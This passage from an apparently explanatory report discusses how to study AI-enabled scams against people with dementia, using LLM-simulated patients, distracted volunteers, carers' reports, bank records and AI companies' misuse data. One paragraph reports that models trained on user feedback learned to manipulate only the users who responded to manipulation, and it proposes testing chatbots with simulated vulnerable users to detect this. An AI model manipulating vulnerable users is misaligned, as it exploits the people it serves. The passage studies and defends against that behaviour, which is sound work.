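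Dementia is a harder test of simulation. The simulator in *An Interactive LLM-Based Simulator for Dementia-Related Activities of Daily Living* (2026) imitates a person at a chosen stage of dementia, and experts judge the result. The paper warns that without careful checks the behaviour may be unrealistic, stereotyped or clinically implausible. In *LETGAMES* (2026), a study of games for cognitive training, GPT-4o played patients with cognitive impairment, as did five healthy people with doctorates who had read about the condition. Agreement between GPT-4o and these five people would show that the model shares educated people's idea of dementia, which may be wrong.

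In *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026), language models played both scammer and target. The paper acknowledges that this setup can't capture the full range of human behaviour. Real people have emotional reactions and can act outside the conversation, for example by ringing a daughter.

A better check would be to have models simulate the members of an ageing study before a real test, then compare the predicted and actual rates of compliance. In Chicago, for instance, an accurate simulation would have predicted that people with dementia were less likely to come to the phone but more likely to comply if they did. The comparison should use unpublished results, since a model may have been trained on the published ones.

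Developers can already use simulated targets to test whether a chatbot treats vulnerable users differently. As an earlier section described, models trained on user feedback have learned to manipulate only the users who responded to manipulation. A developer can therefore simulate users who repeat questions, forget what they have said or mention that they live alone, and see whether the chatbot manipulates them more than others. This doesn't require predicting what real people would do, because the simulated users only need to seem vulnerable. If the chatbot does manipulate them more, the developer has found a serious problem without exposing vulnerable people to it.

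### Can tired people stand in for impaired ones?

Healthy people also have poor judgement at times. HRA's guidance on capacity covers temporary conditions such as concussion and intoxication, but ordinary tiredness or distraction rarely removes the ability to consent. Researchers could therefore recruit healthy adults and test some of them after a long shift or while they do another task. If AI's advantage over a human caller grew when people were distracted, that would matter in its own right, because anyone can be distracted when a scammer contacts them.

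Most online studies try to screen out inattentive people. Matsuura, Hasegawa and colleagues (2021), in *Careless Participants Are Essential for Our Phishing Study*, object to this in phishing research, where participants' attention is part of what researchers want to study. A developer could keep inattentive participants and report their results separately, though it would still need to remove bots and people who tick answers at random.

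A distracted 40-year-old is only a partial substitute for a person with dementia. Both may miss a warning sign, but the 40-year-old can notice the mistake an hour later and call the bank. Distraction also doesn't reproduce lasting memory loss or a person's unawareness that their judgement has declined. Even if distraction made no difference to the effect of AI, dementia still might.

### What carers, banks and AI companies can see

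Carers may know about losses that victims would never report, including some that victims hide for fear of losing their independence. Yu and colleagues cite a review of 12 interview-based studies of fraud against older people, which rated every study as having a moderate or high risk of bias. A carer who sees the bank statements can fill some of the gaps in victims' accounts, and can also describe how the person's memory has changed. But carers miss conversations that happen when they are out, and often can't tell whether the caller was an AI. Carers' reports also leave out people who have no carer, who may be in the most danger.

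Banks can see payments, including some that no victim or relative has noticed, and they also have information about exposure to scams. Lawrence Zelvin of the North American bank BMO Financial Group told Reuters that the bank blocks between 150,000 and 200,000 phishing emails to its own employees each month. He is convinced that criminals now use AI to write them, but the count can't prove it. Payment records likewise rarely show what persuaded the customer to pay, and they contain no measure of cognition unless researchers link them to medical records, as they have done with credit files.

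AI companies see more of the scammer's side. Anthropic told Reuters that it had caught people using its Claude models for phishing and banned them. Heiding and Lermen cite an OpenAI report that it had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks. Such records can show which scams are spreading and which groups scammers say they want to reach. They usually can't show who replied or paid, and they miss scammers who run a model on their own computers. But when someone talks directly to a company's chatbot, the company can see the whole conversation. It could look for signs that a confused user believes the chatbot is human or plans to meet it.

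Heiding and Lermen argue that governments should consider making this kind of monitoring compulsory, with possible liability for losses caused by inadequate safety measures. Compulsory reports might make companies' data easier to compare. But data from released models arrive only after people have been exposed to those models, so the data can correct a bad estimate but can't replace the test that should have been done before release.

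Banks and AI companies could also run experiments that deceive nobody. A bank could delay large payments to new recipients by a day for a random half of its customers, then compare fraud losses between the two halves. The difference would show how much the delay protects people, including customers with dementia who could not consent to a fake scam. Researchers who only analysed anonymised records from the trial would not need the special approval that the Mental Capacity Act requires for a fake call. However, the trial would not show how much of the remaining fraud was due to AI.
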